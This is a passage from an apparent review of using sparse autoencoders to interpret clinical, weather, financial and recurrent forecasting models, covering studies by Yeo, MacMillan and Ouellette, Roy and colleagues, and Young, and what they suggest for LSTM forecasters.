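A language model can label learned features when the channels have well-known names. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied networks that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data with up to 135 channels. Their autoencoder ties each learned feature to a short list of channels and up to four time windows. A language model then writes a label based on the raw values of those channels in those windows, taken from the patients in whom the learned feature was most active.

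Some of the learned features linked to high mortality corresponded to respiratory failure, and others to shock that required drugs to maintain blood pressure. Four clinicians rated 30 of the labels, with average scores from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. These ratings show that the labels were medically plausible, but not that the network used the concepts. Yeo and colleagues have separate evidence that it did, because removing the features they ranked as important harmed the predictions more than removing features in random order.

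Yeo and colleagues also had a language model write explanations of individual predictions, using either the learned features or importance maps. A second language model judged that the explanations based on learned features showed more concept-level reasoning than those based on integrated gradients, an importance-map method, in 33 of 50 comparisons, and less in 15. The majority votes of the four clinicians also favored the learned features. When Yeo and colleagues withheld the labels, the learned features no longer had a clear advantage. They acknowledge that a language model knows enough medicine to write a fluent explanation from almost any source, so a good explanation may not describe the network's reasoning.

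Weather data have locations, which offer another way to name learned features. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on GraphCast, a model that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and takes its own forecasts as input to predict further ahead. GraphCast carries no hidden state from one forecast to the next. They note that interpretation is more straightforward for text because "concepts in language are described in language". For GraphCast, they could map each feature's activity and recognise deserts, rainforests and bands of tropical rain.

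Two learned features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette present this only as a correlation. Sea ice follows the seasons, so any seasonal pattern will match it to some degree. An autoencoder trained on an untrained GraphCast also produced features with yearly cycles. Other features followed the model's internal grid and were often unrelated to the weather.

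The evidence for a tropical cyclone feature is much stronger. To find it, MacMillan and Ouellette used a separate data set in which people had marked the storms. They scored each learned feature with F1, which balances the share of storm locations it finds against the share of its detections that are correct. The best one scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. They then changed its strength while GraphCast was running:

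```
edited activity = original activity + γ × activation × direction of the learned feature
```

Because the edit starts from the original activity, errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction don't affect the forecast. With γ at zero, GraphCast runs exactly as before. In forecasts of Hurricane Ida, positive values of γ gave a stronger storm and negative values a weaker one, and for moderate changes the winds remained in balance with the air pressure. The largest increase, 50 percent, produced a physically impossible runaway storm. A vague label such as "high volatility" would not have led to such specific predictions about wind and pressure.

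### What exists for recurrent networks

No published study appears to apply a sparse autoencoder to the hidden state of an LSTM or xLSTM forecaster. The nearest evidence comes from state-space models, which are also recurrent, and most of it concerns language. Tools for state-space models are also scarcer than those for Transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a downloadable sparse autoencoder for the Transformer but had to train a new one for Mamba, a state-space language model.

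Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied a forecaster in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They trained a Mamba model on about 21 years of daily data for large US companies and tried to match its learned features to rising, falling and sideways markets. At first the match was perfect, with an F1 score of 1.00. But three of the model's inputs overlapped with the data that defined the market types, and the model had been trained partly to predict those types. After the researchers removed both shortcuts, the score dropped to 0.398. An untrained Mamba scored 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435.

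The perfect score required both shortcuts, since neither alone gave more than about 0.40. Roy and colleagues withdrew their earlier findings and published the comparison as a warning. Their result leaves open whether sparse autoencoders fail on recurrent forecasters. The model had no skill at predicting returns on new data, so it may have learned little about markets for an autoencoder to find. The autoencoder also seems to have received the layers' outputs rather than their recurrent memory, because its input vectors had 256 numbers and each layer's memory has 512 × 16 = 8,192.

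*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) worked directly on the stored memory in the recurrent layers of language models. Each token adds a matrix to this memory, and Young made the learned features matrices of the same form, so that one could replace a real update. In 92.4 percent of cases in Gated DeltaNet, this replacement kept the final output closer to normal than deleting the update did. In Mamba-2, the figure was 88.1 percent.

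An LSTM's update to its cell state, i_t ⊙ g_t, is an ordinary vector, so a standard sparse autoencoder could be trained on it in much the same way. Naming the learned features would be harder for time series, because Young described features by the text around them, such as newly introduced proper nouns. Fewer than 1 percent of the features had a close match when Young trained again from a different random start, so a name found in one run may not apply to anything in the next.

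The designs made for time series don't fit an LSTM easily either. Both TSAE and the clinical autoencoder need internal activity that can still be traced to individual channels, and an ordinary LSTM mixes the channels together. The results of Yeo and colleagues suggest that this separation matters. In a removal test on a network that combines Mamba with a Transformer, their method scored 0.097, ahead of 0.062 for temporal saliency rescaling. On another network, which they say does not keep channels separate enough, their method fell behind, scoring 0.016 against 0.071 for rescaling. The LSTM variant by Guo and colleagues might be a better match than an ordinary LSTM because it keeps its channels apart.

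*TimeSAE* (2026) applies its autoencoder to the input series and treats the predictor as a black box. The method should therefore work with an LSTM as easily as with a Transformer, but it can't show what the LSTM stores.

A method developed for language models may suit recurrent forecasters better. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each learned feature has a fading memory of its own:

```
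state_t = λ × state_(t-1) + (1 − λ) × activation_t
```

With λ at 0.9, this is the rainfall unit. Training sets a separate λ, and so a separate time constant, for each learned feature. In a river model, a time constant of several months would suggest snow or groundwater, and one of a few days would suggest the upper soil. This would narrow down what the feature might represent before anyone compared it with records of snow, groundwater or soil.
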